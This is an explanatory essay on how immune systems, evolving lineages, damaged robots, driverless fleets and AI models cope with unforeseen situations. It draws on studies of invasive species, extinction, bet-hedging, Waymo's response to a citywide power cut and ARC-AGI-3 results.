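When a microbe enters the body, a few cells usually happen to have receptors that bind to it. Those cells multiply, normally after further signals from other immune cells. As B cells multiply, their receptor genes mutate rapidly, and the cells that bind most tightly tend to leave the most descendants. The Australian immunologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet set out the central idea, clonal selection, in 1957. Because the selection happens among cells inside one animal, the animal can adapt even though most of its cells contribute nothing.

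This search can build on partial success. A cell that binds weakly still multiplies, and some of its descendants may bind better. The body also keeps some of the successful cells for years, so it can respond faster if the same microbe returns. The homeostat has no such memory, so if it adapts to one situation and then to another, it has to search from the beginning when the first situation returns.

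In the early twentieth century, Karl Landsteiner, who had discovered the ABO blood groups, tested how far this ability extends. He attached small synthetic chemicals to proteins and injected them into rabbits. The rabbits produced antibodies that bound to the chemicals and could often distinguish between two versions that differed only in the position of one group of atoms.

This is an unusually clear case of a response to something without precedent, because chemists had only recently made some of these substances and no infection could have prepared the rabbits' ancestors for them. The chemicals' structure was less strange, since they consisted of ordinary atoms and had shapes and electric charges that a protein can bind to. Such small molecules also rarely provoke antibodies unless they are attached to a larger, more familiar carrier such as a protein. And binding to a harmless chemical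 is much easier than surviving a new disease.

The immune system's main weakness is that its cells respond to binding and to chemical signals of danger, which are only rough guides to what will keep the animal healthy. In an allergy, the body attacks something harmless, such as pollen. In type 1 diabetes, immune cells that escaped removal destroy the cells that make insulin.

A first immune response can also come too late, because it typically takes a week or more to build up and some infections kill sooner. Tetanus toxin is so potent that a dangerous amount is too small to produce reliable immunity, so even people who recover from the disease need vaccination against it. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, mutates so fast that new antibodies often fit only earlier versions of the virus. It also destroys the T cells that help organise the response.

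### A robot that learns to limp

Engineers have usually prepared robots for damage by giving them a way to diagnose faults and a plan for each one. This fails if the diagnosis is wrong or if nobody wrote the right plan. The six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) uses a camera to estimate its walking speed instead of diagnosing the damage. If its speed drops, it tries other ways of walking until one is fast enough.

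The robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers define each gait, so trying gaits at random would take far too long. Cully and colleagues therefore did most of the search beforehand, in a computer simulation of the undamaged robot. They classified gaits by how much time each leg spends on the ground, using five levels from never to always. With six legs, this gives 5⁶ = 15,625 types of gait.

The search program starts with random gaits and stores the fastest of each type. It then repeatedly picks a stored gait, alters it at random and keeps the new version if it is the fastest of its type so far. Cully and colleagues ran 40 million of these attempts, which took about two weeks on one computer. The finished map contained about 13,000 gaits.

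A search for only the fastest gait might have produced one that depended on the leg that later broke. The map also holds slower gaits that make little use of one leg or another. In this way it resembles the diversify-and-filter approach that Lehman and colleagues recommend, although here the variety is within one machine.

After an injury, the robot first tries the gait with the highest predicted speed. It then uses the result to correct its predictions for similar gaits. Ignoring measurement noise, the correction after one trial is

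new prediction = old prediction + s × (measured speed − predicted speed of the gait tried),

where s measures similarity to the gait that the robot tried. It is 1 for the same gait and close to 0 for a very different one. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for the first gait, but the robot manages only 0.05. A similar gait, with s at 0.8 and a prediction of 0.28, drops to 0.08. A very different gait with the same prediction and s at 0.1 drops only to about 0.26. One failure thus counts against a whole family of gaits, and the robot moves on to another family. It stops when it finds a gait that reaches at least 90 percent of the best speed it still predicts for any gait.

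Cully and colleagues tested each kind of damage 40 times and compared the results with those of a standard gait designed by hand. The table gives the median speeds.

| Damage | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found by trial and error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

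The median recovery took 66 seconds and eight trials. The undamaged robot walked at 0.32 metres per second with the same method, so the damaged robot regained about half to three-quarters of its normal speed. The method also worked for an eight-jointed robotic arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. With 14 kinds of damage, the arm usually found a way to do this in less than 30 seconds.

The map made this speed possible. When Cully and colleagues applied a standard version of the search method directly to the 36 numbers, without the map, it found no gait that worked. The map came from a physics simulator, a program that uses the laws of mechanics to calculate how bodies move and collide. Nobody told the robot what a missing leg was or how to walk without one, but its designers relied on a detailed theory of how an intact robot moves. They also chose speed as the measure of success and decided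 how to classify the gaits. The choice of classification mattered little, since six descriptors picked at random from a list of 63 gave similar results.

The researchers chose the injuries themselves, so the damage was unforeseen only in the sense that the method had no prior information about it. Recovery also depends on some stored gait still working. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a 2018 successor called reset-free trial and error. It also computes a map of behaviours in advance, but it is meant to let a robot learn as it goes, without someone returning it to a starting point after every trial. That would be useful for a robot working far from people. The method assumes that some of the best behaviours for the intact robot will also work after damage. According to the 2019 paper, this assumption holds mainly for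 complex robots, such as humanoids and machines with many legs. A cart with two driven wheels has few alternatives when one of them jams.

### When trial and error can work

The homeostat, the immune system and the robot all survive their failed trials. A bad setting delays the homeostat by a few seconds, a useless B cell is one among billions, and a poor gait leaves the robot limping for a little longer. A learner that dies in its first trial can't try again, so, as Ashby pointed out, the limit that triggers a change must lie well inside the limit of survival. Sudden dangers push the learner past both limits at once. A stalking cat, he noted, keeps everything looking peaceful to its prey for as long as it can, so the first sign of trouble comes too late to help.

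Trial and error also requires failure to produce a signal, and the signal has to reflect what matters. Ashby described a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. As a small child she had broken an arm without complaint, and more than once her mother smelled burning flesh and found her leaning against a hot stove. Her body was in danger, but nothing prompted her to change what she was doing. Similarly, an animal will spit out a bitter poison but is helpless against a tasteless one.

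How long a system waits before judging a response matters too. It may reject a response that was about to succeed if it gives up too soon, but the damage mounts if it persists too long with a bad one. For this reason, Ashby had to build a delay of two or three seconds into the homeostat, which was long enough to tell whether its magnets would settle. That delay would be far too short to judge a diet whose effects take twenty years to appear.

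Trial and error can succeed only if at least one of the system's possible responses works, as the law of requisite variety implies. Random variation can produce responses that nobody planned, but only within the range that the system's construction allows. The homeostat can reverse a current and the robot can choose among thousands of gaits, but neither can add parts to itself, such as a fifth magnet or a new leg.

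Finally, the problem has to last longer than the search. In the example with 1,000 parts, suppose the world changes every 100 trials and makes all the old settings useless. A system that adjusts one part at a time needs about 2,000 trials, so it never catches up. One that adjusts all parts in parallel needs about 11 trials, so it spends most of its time well adapted.

If the same conditions keep returning, a system may find one response that suits them all. Ashby showed this by repeatedly reversing one of the homeostat's connections. The machine kept changing its settings until it reached one that was stable with the connection either way round. But this kind of search becomes very slow as the number of conditions grows. Suppose each setting has a one-in-ten chance of suiting any given condition, and the machine takes one second on average to find a setting for one of them. A setting that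 suits three conditions takes about 100 seconds to find, and one that suits twenty takes more than 300 billion years. The immune system largely avoids this difficulty because it keeps separate memory cells for different infections, so a child who recovers from chickenpox keeps her immunity to mumps.

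## What the record of evolution shows

Lehman and colleagues claim that organisms often cope with situations nobody could have foreseen, and most of their examples are organisms that did cope. Successes are easier to find than failures. People soon notice a mussel that blocks a power plant's water pipes, but an insect that arrives in a crate of fruit and dies without finding a mate usually leaves no record. Biologists have to count the failures too to judge how often organisms cope.

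### How often introduced species succeed

The best-known estimate is the "tens rule", which Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed in *The Varying Success of Invaders* (1996). About one in ten imported species turns up in the wild, one in ten of those establishes a lasting population, and one in ten of those becomes a pest. Williamson used "one in ten" to mean anything from 5 to 20 percent. If the rule holds, people import about a thousand species for every one that becomes a pest like the zebra mussel.

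Later counts give higher rates. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) followed freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. About half of the introduced species established themselves, and about half of those spread. Across 102 published tests covering many kinds of organism, about a quarter of plants and invertebrates and half of vertebrates got through each step of an invasion. At those rates, about one plant or invertebrate species in 64 would get through three steps, and about one vertebrate species in eight.

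For plants, *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) checks the last step, from established to invasive, using a database of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive species. Based on this work, NE CASC, a climate research centre in the north-eastern United States, suggests a "twenties rule". Worldwide averages for the share of established species that become invasive range from 17 to 25 percent, but the average for the north-eastern states and nearby Canadian provinces is only 11.1 percent.

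All these percentages count species rather than arrivals. A species that fails nineteen times and succeeds on the twentieth attempt counts as a success, so the rates tend to rise as people keep moving organisms around. The records also miss many species that never established themselves. Both effects make the percentages higher than the chance that a given group of newcomers will survive.

According to the US National Academies, about 10 percent of the insect species introduced into a new range establish themselves. The rate is about 33 percent for species that specialists carefully choose and release to control weeds and pests. The gap suggests that an explicit theory of what an insect needs is helpful. But planned releases can also involve more insects, and Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, describe the number of founding individuals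 as a consistent influence on success. Even with both advantages, two-thirds of the chosen species fail to establish themselves. *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations* attributes the high failure rate of planned introductions to the genetics and small numbers of the founding populations, since the planners have already picked a suitable environment.

These rates don't show how unfamiliar the new surroundings were. Climate is one thing biologists can compare. Broennimann, Petitpierre and colleagues (2021), in *Distance to native climatic niche margins explains establishment success of alien mammals*, relate a mammal's chance of establishing itself to how far the new climate lies from the edge of its native climate range. *Global Patterns of Niche Changes in Alien Mammals* (2026) covers mammals that have already established themselves. They mostly stayed in climates like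 those they had at home, and most had not yet spread into all the familiar climates available to them. Models based only on a species' native range generally predicted well where it would live after it was introduced elsewhere.

A familiar climate can still contain unfamiliar diseases, competitors and predators, so these mammals may have coped with much that was new. But their success is weaker evidence of robustness to the unforeseen than the distance they travelled might suggest. The evidence best supports a modest version of claim 3, that organisms often cope with unforeseen situations. Many species can live where their ancestors never did, but mostly in places similar to their native range, and a large share of introductions fail.

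### Whether long survival makes a lineage safer

Diversify-and-filter is supposed to leave robust lineages behind because fragile ones die out. Lehman and colleagues connect this to the Lindy effect, the idea that something that has already lasted a long time is likely to outlast something new. Their example of a surviving lineage is the coelacanth, a fish that has persisted for 400 million years.

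A few very old lineages would exist even if age gave no protection. Suppose 1,024 lineages each have an even chance of dying out in every period of 40 million years, however old they are. After 400 million years, or ten such periods, one lineage would remain on average. It would look robust, but it would be no safer than the other 1,023 had been.

Older lineages can also be safer on average even if no lineage becomes safer over time. If half the lineages in a group are sturdy, with a 10 percent chance of extinction every million years, and half are fragile, with a 30 percent chance, the average risk starts at 20 percent. After five million years, 59 percent of the sturdy lineages remain but only 17 percent of the fragile ones, so the survivors' average risk is about 14 percent. It keeps falling until almost all the fragile lineages are gone, then stays near 10 percent, so greater age no longer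 indicates lower risk.

The American biologist Leigh Van Valen looked for such a pattern in fossils. In *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973), he counted how many genera or families in a larger group survived to each age. If the risk of extinction is constant, the number still alive at age t is

N(t) = N₀e^(−λt),

where N₀ is the number at the start and λ is the rate of extinction. The logarithm of N(t) then falls in a straight line. The line would flatten with age if old lineages were safer, and steepen if they wore out.

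Van Valen found nearly straight lines for most of the groups he examined, from microscopic plankton to mammals. The slopes differed, so some kinds of organism died out faster than others, but within a group, old members seemed as likely to die out as young ones.

He explained this with the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place. A lineage adapts, but so do its predators, parasites and competitors, so it never gets further ahead. This fits one of the mechanisms Lehman and colleagues propose, in which organisms keep creating new situations for one another. It also counts against their appeal to the Lindy effect, because past survival may be a poor guide to future survival if rivals keep changing the conditions a lineage faces.

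Later work found that extinction risk does sometimes vary with age. *The Red Queen revisited* (Finnegan, Payne and Wang, 2008) examined the extinction of marine genera over more than 500 million years. In most periods, older genera were less likely to die out, and differences in geographic range and number of species did not fully explain this. But the advantage of age was greatest among the youngest genera, and among older ones risk was not associated with age. This pattern would appear if fragile lineages died out early and sturdy ones survived. Finnegan and colleagues also warned that gaps in the fossil record, or the way biologists define a genus, might have produced it.

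Evidence about species is less consistent. Hagen, Andermann and colleagues (2018) studied land carnivores in *Estimating age-dependent extinction*, using a method that allows for species missing from the fossil record. In fossils from the past 40 million years, young species had the highest extinction rate. But when they analysed a family tree of living carnivores, the risk appeared to rise with a species' age.

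The evidence is consistent with a weak Lindy effect. A genus that has survived its first few million years probably isn't especially fragile. But there is much less reason to think that a genus that has lasted 200 million years is safer than one that has lasted 100 million.

### When different traits decide who survives

A lineage's record also reflects the particular dangers it has faced. In *Background and mass extinctions* (1986), the American palaeontologist David Jablonski compared how late Cretaceous clams and snails fared during the long stretches when extinction ran at its ordinary rate and during the mass extinction that ended the period about 66 million years ago.

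In ordinary times, survival was associated with larvae that feed as they drift in the plankton, wide geographic ranges, and genera that contained many species. Drifting larvae can carry a species to distant coasts. A storm or a local change in sea level is unlikely to destroy every population of a widespread species, and a genus with twenty species can lose several and still survive.

During the mass extinction, none of these features made much difference. Genera that occupied many regions survived better, regardless of how small a range each of their species had. Millions of years of ordinary extinction had favoured several traits that gave little protection when conditions changed drastically.

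This result is evidence against the idea that surviving many threats prepares a lineage for any threat. It supports spreading risk, at least across places. A genus with one species on each of several coasts had an advantage in a catastrophe unlike anything in its recent history. But Jablonski's comparison doesn't show whether variety in behaviour or body form would have helped as well.

A wide geographic range also gives only limited protection against extinction. *The effect of geographic range on extinction risk during background and mass extinction* (Payne and Finnegan, 2007) examined sea-floor invertebrates across roughly 500 million years. A wide range usually improved a genus's chances of survival, but this advantage tended to shrink in mass extinctions. A disturbance that reaches every ocean at once can kill animals that share the same weakness wherever they live.

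### Hedging against bad years

Biologists can explain precisely how a lineage can prepare for one kind of uncertainty through bet-hedging, which means accepting a lower average yield in exchange for smaller losses in bad times. Desert plants that live for a single season do this by leaving some seeds dormant in the soil, even in a year when it rains.

Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely. A seed that germinates leaves 4 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while a dormant seed survives either kind of year with probability 0.9. If a fraction g of the seeds germinates each year, the number of seeds is multiplied by

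4g + 0.9(1 − g)

in a good year and by 0.9(1 − g) in a bad one. The average of these two figures is the expected yield, which rises steadily with g. But good and bad years happen one after another, so their effects multiply. Over a long period, the typical yearly growth is the square root of the two figures multiplied together.

| Seeds that germinate | Multiplier in a good year | Multiplier in a bad year | Expected yield | Long-run growth per year |
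|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −10% |
| 35% | 1.99 | 0.59 | 1.29 | +7.8% |
| 70% | 3.07 | 0.27 | 1.67 | −9% |
| All | 4.00 | 0 | 2.00 | extinction |

If every seed germinates, the expected yield is at its highest, but the first bad year kills the whole population. The chance of lasting ten years is about one in a thousand. Long-run growth is fastest when about 35 percent germinate, although the expected yield falls to 1.29. The population grows in the long run if anywhere from about 12 to 59 percent germinate, so the exact fraction isn't critical.

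In *Bet hedging in a guild of desert annuals* (2007), the ecologist Lawrence Venable analyzed 22 years of records on ten species of desert plant. In the species whose reproductive success varied most from year to year, a smaller share of seeds germinated, as the theory predicts.

Natural selection sets the germination rate without any plant having to calculate it. Lineages that germinate too freely die out in bad years, and those that hold back too much produce fewer offspring than their competitors in good ones. Drought is not an unknown unknown for the surviving lineages, because past generations went through many bad years and the germination rate now suits how often they occur.

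A new danger can turn the same strategy into a weakness. Suppose a fungus reaches the desert and attacks dormant seeds, so that a fraction s of them survives each year instead of 0.9. With the best possible choice of g, the long-run multiplier is

√(4s / (4 − s)),

which is above 1 only when s is greater than 0.8. If the fungus lowers survival to 0.75, the population shrinks by about 4 percent a year even if it could switch at once to the best germination rate. If the fungus kills every dormant seed, the plants last only until the next bad year. The seed bank was a hedge against drought, and nothing about drought favoured seeds that could resist this fungus.

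### Whether selection can prepare a lineage for change

A lineage might do better if it could change quickly when something new happened. Lehman and colleagues think selection can favour this capacity, partly through facilitated variation. This means that organisms develop in ways that make random mutations more likely to produce something useful, such as a working sixth finger.

In *Facilitated Variation* (2008), Parter, Kashtan and Alon tested this with computer simulations that evolved logic circuits and the folded shapes of RNA molecules. In some runs the goal stayed fixed, while in others it changed from time to time, with each goal combining the same smaller goals in a different way. For example, one goal for a circuit with four inputs might be to output "yes" only if the first two inputs differ and the last two also differ. The next might be to output "yes" if either pair differs.

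Populations that evolved under these changing goals adapted quickly to combinations they had not encountered before, and even to goals that included one entirely new part. Their circuits also evolved separate modules for separate tasks, so a mutation could alter one function without damaging the rest.

The new goals had much in common with the old ones. Some combined the same parts in a new way, and others had one unfamiliar part but kept the rest. Selection had produced modules that fit this shared structure, which was possible because the researchers had built every goal in the same way. The modules would not have helped with a goal that had none of these parts.

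*How evolution learns to generalise* (2017), by Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, examines when selection finds a regularity like this and when it merely memorises. They simulated a network of interacting genes that determines an organism's adult traits. The traits came in blocks, each with several possible forms, and past environments had favoured only some of the combinations. For instance, three blocks with two forms each allow eight combinations, of which past environments might have favoured three. They then checked which adult forms the evolved networks tended to produce.

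Without further pressure, the networks mostly reproduced the combinations that had succeeded before. This resembles overfitting in machine learning, where a model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. The networks produced useful new combinations more often when the environment was somewhat noisy, or when selection penalized each connection between genes. A preference for few connections worked best, because it removed accidental links between blocks. A changing environment is therefore not enough to produce the capacity to adapt, which can also depend on the details of how selection acts. Here too, the unseen targets consisted of the old blocks.

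Living bacteria provide a stricter test because researchers can't design their genes to fit the argument. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) grew lineages of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a common soil bacterium. Each lineage had to evolve repeatedly between making cellulose and not making it. If a lineage failed to produce the required mutants in time, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a successful lineage. This is the filter of Lehman and colleagues on a small scale, since a lineage could continue only if it kept evolving the next required change.

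After more than 500 mutations across the experiment, one lineage had acquired a genetic switch, a short stretch of DNA that had become repeated in a gene that affects cellulose production. Cells easily gain or lose a copy of such a repeat when they duplicate their DNA, which turns the gene off or on. This stretch mutated up to 10,000 times as fast as it had in the original bacteria, so the lineage could move quickly between the two states. Some disease-causing bacteria have similar switches, which help them evade the immune system.

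The experiment is strong evidence that selection among lineages can improve their ability to evolve, even though selection has no foresight. It does not show that selection can prepare lineages for the unforeseen, because the bacteria had to move between the same two states each time. A third state would need a mutation somewhere else, and there is no reason to expect a similar switch there. The researchers removed failing lineages promptly and without exception, whereas a wild lineage may go thousands of generations between such tests.

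In all three studies, selection prepared lineages for future conditions that combined elements of their past ones. This is an advantage over only repeating old solutions, and it may matter a lot in nature because many new situations reuse old elements, as Lake Erie did for the mussel.

### What protection does to the parts beneath it

Adaptation can also create weaknesses that stay hidden while things go well. In *Robustness and complexity*, the biologist Steven Frank (2023) describes one way this might happen. He argues that when a system protects itself against the failure of its parts, the parts tend to get worse. He calls this the paradox of robustness.

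His main biological example is cancer. The body has several defences against it, including brakes on cell division and a program that makes damaged cells kill themselves. If a species evolves another defence, its members are safer at first. But a mutation that weakens one of the older defences now does less harm, so selection removes it less reliably. Over many generations the older defences may decay, leaving the species dependent on the new one.

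The same logic applies to computer storage. Suppose a company keeps its data on one expensive drive that has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year. It switches to two cheaper drives, each with a full copy of the data and a 5 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent and nobody replaces a broken drive during the year, the chance of losing both copies is 0.25 percent, a quarter of the original risk, even though each drive is five times as likely to fail. If the company then buys even cheaper drives with a 10 percent failure rate, the risk returns to 1 percent, and the company has given up all of the extra protection in exchange for cheaper drives.

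This arithmetic assumes that the drives fail separately. If a power surge destroyed both, the data would be lost however many copies they held. Similarly, an organism's protective layer may deal well with the ordinary failures that shaped it, in which one part fails at a time, but leave the organism more exposed to a new event that disables the layer itself.

Frank considers the logic so simple that it must be true, but he is unsure how much of biology it explains. He says compelling biological examples are hard to find, because researchers would have to show when a protection appeared and then trace the decline of the parts it protects. The best case he could find was the history of computer drives, where engineers chose cheaper parts once arrays of drives could tolerate failures. Natural selection need not lead to a similar decline, especially if a part has other functions that keep it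 in good condition.

A related process in cells is easier to observe. A protein called Hsp90 helps other proteins fold into working shapes, including some mutated proteins that would otherwise misfold. Those mutations do little harm while Hsp90 works normally, so they can accumulate. If something then interferes with Hsp90, many of their effects appear at once.

Most of the newly exposed differences are likely to be harmful. But the biologist Susan Lindquist, who studied Hsp90, thought some of the hidden variation might suit a changed environment and let a population adapt quickly. The same protection could therefore leave most individuals more fragile while giving natural selection more variation to act on in the lineage. Which effect matters more in a new situation depends on how many individuals survive and whether any of the hidden variants help.

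## How trained machines meet the unforeseen

Most trained machines learn from cases their designers could collect, so one might expect them to handle new mixtures of those cases well and anything stranger badly. Lehman and colleagues expected roughly this when they published their argument in January 2025. Their examples included a car driving in a foreign country, a fleet of identical cars caught in the same rare conditions, and a set of puzzles called ARC. Events have since tested all three to some extent.

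### Driving in another country

Lehman and colleagues called it exceedingly ambitious to train a driving system only in the United States and then use it in Britain without further training. Engineers call this zero-shot transfer. Wayve, a London company, has taken to the US a system it developed on British roads.

According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, which reports the company's own results, the system did worse in the US at first. Its performance improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American driving, and a further 400 hours led to a 40-fold improvement. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Wayve collected the 500 hours over eight weeks, which would take a person driving an hour a day about sixteen months, and that the system ended up "approaching" its British performance. It had to learn American road signs, how to merge onto a freeway and when to turn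 right at a red light.

These multiples are hard to interpret without the starting rate. A 40-fold improvement would mean a supervisor took over once every 40 miles if the starting rate was once a mile, but once every 4,000 miles if it was once every 100. Still, Lehman and colleagues were right that the system would need local practice, though by Wayve's account it needed only a modest amount.

Wayve (2025) then set out to drive a single model in 500 cities by the end of the year with no retraining, and reported reaching 90 cities in 90 days. One of its investors, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, says the total has since passed 500 and describes the driving as zero-shot, which here means that engineers did not tune the model for each city. The training data came from more than 70 countries, so the model may have already trained on driving under a country's traffic rules before it reached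 a particular city there. That would make the feat closer to driving in a new city under familiar rules than to driving in a new country.

Broad training seems to help. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that a model trained on British, American and German data did better in all the regions than models trained only on local data. This may be because training on several countries gives a system some evidence about which parts of driving differ between countries and which stay the same.

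All of these figures come from Wayve or an investor. A list of cities doesn't show how often the system needed correcting. A stronger test would have outsiders count interventions per mile on the system's first day in a country absent from its training data, though a new country is still a foreseeable change rather than an unknown unknown.

### When a whole fleet meets the same surprise

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs a driverless taxi service, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

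Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant before it crosses, and waits until it gets an answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the assistant advises the car on the safest action, and the car normally follows that advice. The assistant doesn't take control of the car.

In a later filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that the first signals failed at about noon and that the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level. Answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections while traffic built up around them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

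Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of a car that could not proceed without help. Over 96 percent of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency crews had to move.

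Lehman and colleagues had warned about a fleet failure in which rare weather is too much for every car to handle. These cars, however, could recognise a dark traffic signal and usually crossed the intersection. The weak point was their procedure of stopping to ask when in doubt. This is a sensible precaution for one car, but every request lengthens the wait for the others.

A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. If 35 arrive each minute, few cars wait long. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front.

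Copies of one policy are especially likely to cause such a surge because they respond to the same conditions in the same way. If 800 cars each have a 1 percent chance of needing help in any hour, and their troubles are unrelated, about eight will need help in a typical hour. More than 20 will need help less than once in ten thousand hours, so a team that can help 20 cars an hour will almost always be enough.

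Now suppose the cars need help only during power cuts, which happen in one hour out of a hundred, and every car needs it then. Each car still has a 1 percent chance of needing help in any given hour, and the average is still eight cars an hour. But during a power cut, the same team faces 800 requests. Someone looking only at a single car's average record could not tell the two fleets apart. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar mistake behind the mortgage crisis of 2007, in models built on the assumption that defaults on high-risk loans could not become highly correlated.

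A fleet with several different policies would spread some of this risk, as diversify-and-filter suggests, but this would not have helped much in San Francisco if all the policies had relied on the same assistants.

Identical cars are also easier to fix, because lessons from one bad evening can improve all of them, whereas a useful mutation has to spread through a population over generations. Waymo announced a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about regional outages. It has also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that the cars there ask less often. These changes are designed for power outages, though, and may not help with the next unforeseen problem.

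The power cut may not have been the kind of surprise that interests Lehman and colleagues. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, calls the conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable". He and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already urged companies and regulators to plan for lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. Waymo also knew about power cuts, and says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller ones. It had adopted the procedure when its service was new and was still adapting it to a larger fleet.

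Smith also noticed that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. To clear them, someone may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. If the power cut had taken down all wireless communication, the cars could not have received any help.

### Games without instructions

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a series of tests based on the theory that trained models struggle to acquire skills their training data barely covers. In the early versions, the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Lehman and colleagues noted that these puzzles had stymied language models until shortly before they wrote, and took this as a sign that the models were weak at handling the unfamiliar. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, released a harder test, ARC-AGI-3.

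It consists of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the available actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games require only very basic knowledge, and people can solve all of them. The foundation had about 500 members of the public play them and uses the median number of actions people needed as a standard of efficiency. A player that finds the answer after thousands of random moves therefore gets little credit.

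Leading models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model.

The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it keeps between requests. The Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same interface, lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Only the 62.7 percent figure can be compared directly with results from other companies' models.

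Some of the earlier failures may have had more to do with memory than with novelty, since a model that loses its reasoning after every move would do badly even at a game it knew. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on similar features for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, where no leading model had solved any level beyond the first with the official harness, Sol solved all six with OpenAI's harness.

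Astra's play is evidence that trained models can do more than repeat what they have practised. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do next. In a separate trial where it could write and run programs, it wrote one to find routes through the maze game, then added rules for combat, modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. At its highest reasoning setting, with the Provider Adapter harness, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

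Lehman and colleagues offer a more sceptical explanation for results like this. A system that has practised on a wide enough range of tasks may not need to learn anything new, because it can use a few actions to identify which familiar kind of task it faces, then carry out a solution it has already mastered. Astra's programs seem to involve more than recognising a familiar task, but how much more depends on how many similar games its training included.

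ARC Prize does not publish the games it uses for these scores, so a particular game can be new to a model. But it does publish sample games, and developers now know that the hidden games are turn-based, follow fixed rules and have a goal. A hidden game is therefore a known unknown, like an exam paper in a familiar subject. The March scores come closer to measuring how models respond to the unforeseen, because developers had had less time to prepare for the format. The models did very badly in March, though poor memory was part of the reason.

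The foundation itself points out that the games are closed-ended and deterministic, unlike the real world. A player can also press a button just to find out what it does and waste a few actions at worst, whereas experimenting is much riskier for a car at a dark intersection.

### Learning on the job

Astra worked out the rules of each game while playing it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make the strongest case for machines that keep learning from their own experience for years. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning.

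They argue that any fixed system can become badly adapted as the world changes. A part may break, a pandemic may alter how people live, or a discovery may make old methods obsolete. An agent that keeps learning could notice the change and adjust. After the power cut, by contrast, Waymo's engineers studied the event and sent the cars new software.

Silver and Sutton also think that learning from people limits what a machine can learn. A machine trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each of these views by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton expect machines will have to do the same.

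They therefore want rewards to come from the consequences of an action rather than from an expert's opinion of it. Someone who eats a cake can give better feedback than someone who reads the recipe. Lehman and colleagues worry similarly about reward models, the networks that stand in for human judges during training. An original solution may be so unlike the reward model's training data that the model fails to rate it highly.

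The best evidence in the essay is AlphaProof, a program that writes mathematical proofs. It started with about 100,000 proofs derived from human work, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a system that checks each step. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But proofs can be checked exactly, and a failed proof does no harm. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents excelled at games and simulations but did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world. They expect newer agents to do so, but the essay is a proposal and reports no experiment showing this.

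*Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton do not explain which observations should count as rewards, or which should dominate when two conflict. They sketch an answer in which a network combines signals to suit the user's goal and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied. For someone who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step count.

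The difficulty is greatest in unforeseen situations, because they can change what a signal means. Before a pandemic, a fitness assistant might reasonably learn that visits to a crowded gym are good for its user. When a new virus arrives, the same visits become dangerous, but the user's heart rate and step counts may look fine until they fall ill. If the user doesn't know about the danger either, they won't complain in time to correct the assistant.

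Silver and Sutton think people can often correct a mistaken reward step by step, as they notice its bad effects. They admit that this is not guaranteed to work, and that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They also say that the time needed to gather experience in the physical world may make AI safer by slowing its self-improvement. The same delay is a handicap for an agent in an emergency. The trouble in San Francisco developed within an hour, and a car could not have learned much about a citywide queue from its own place in it.

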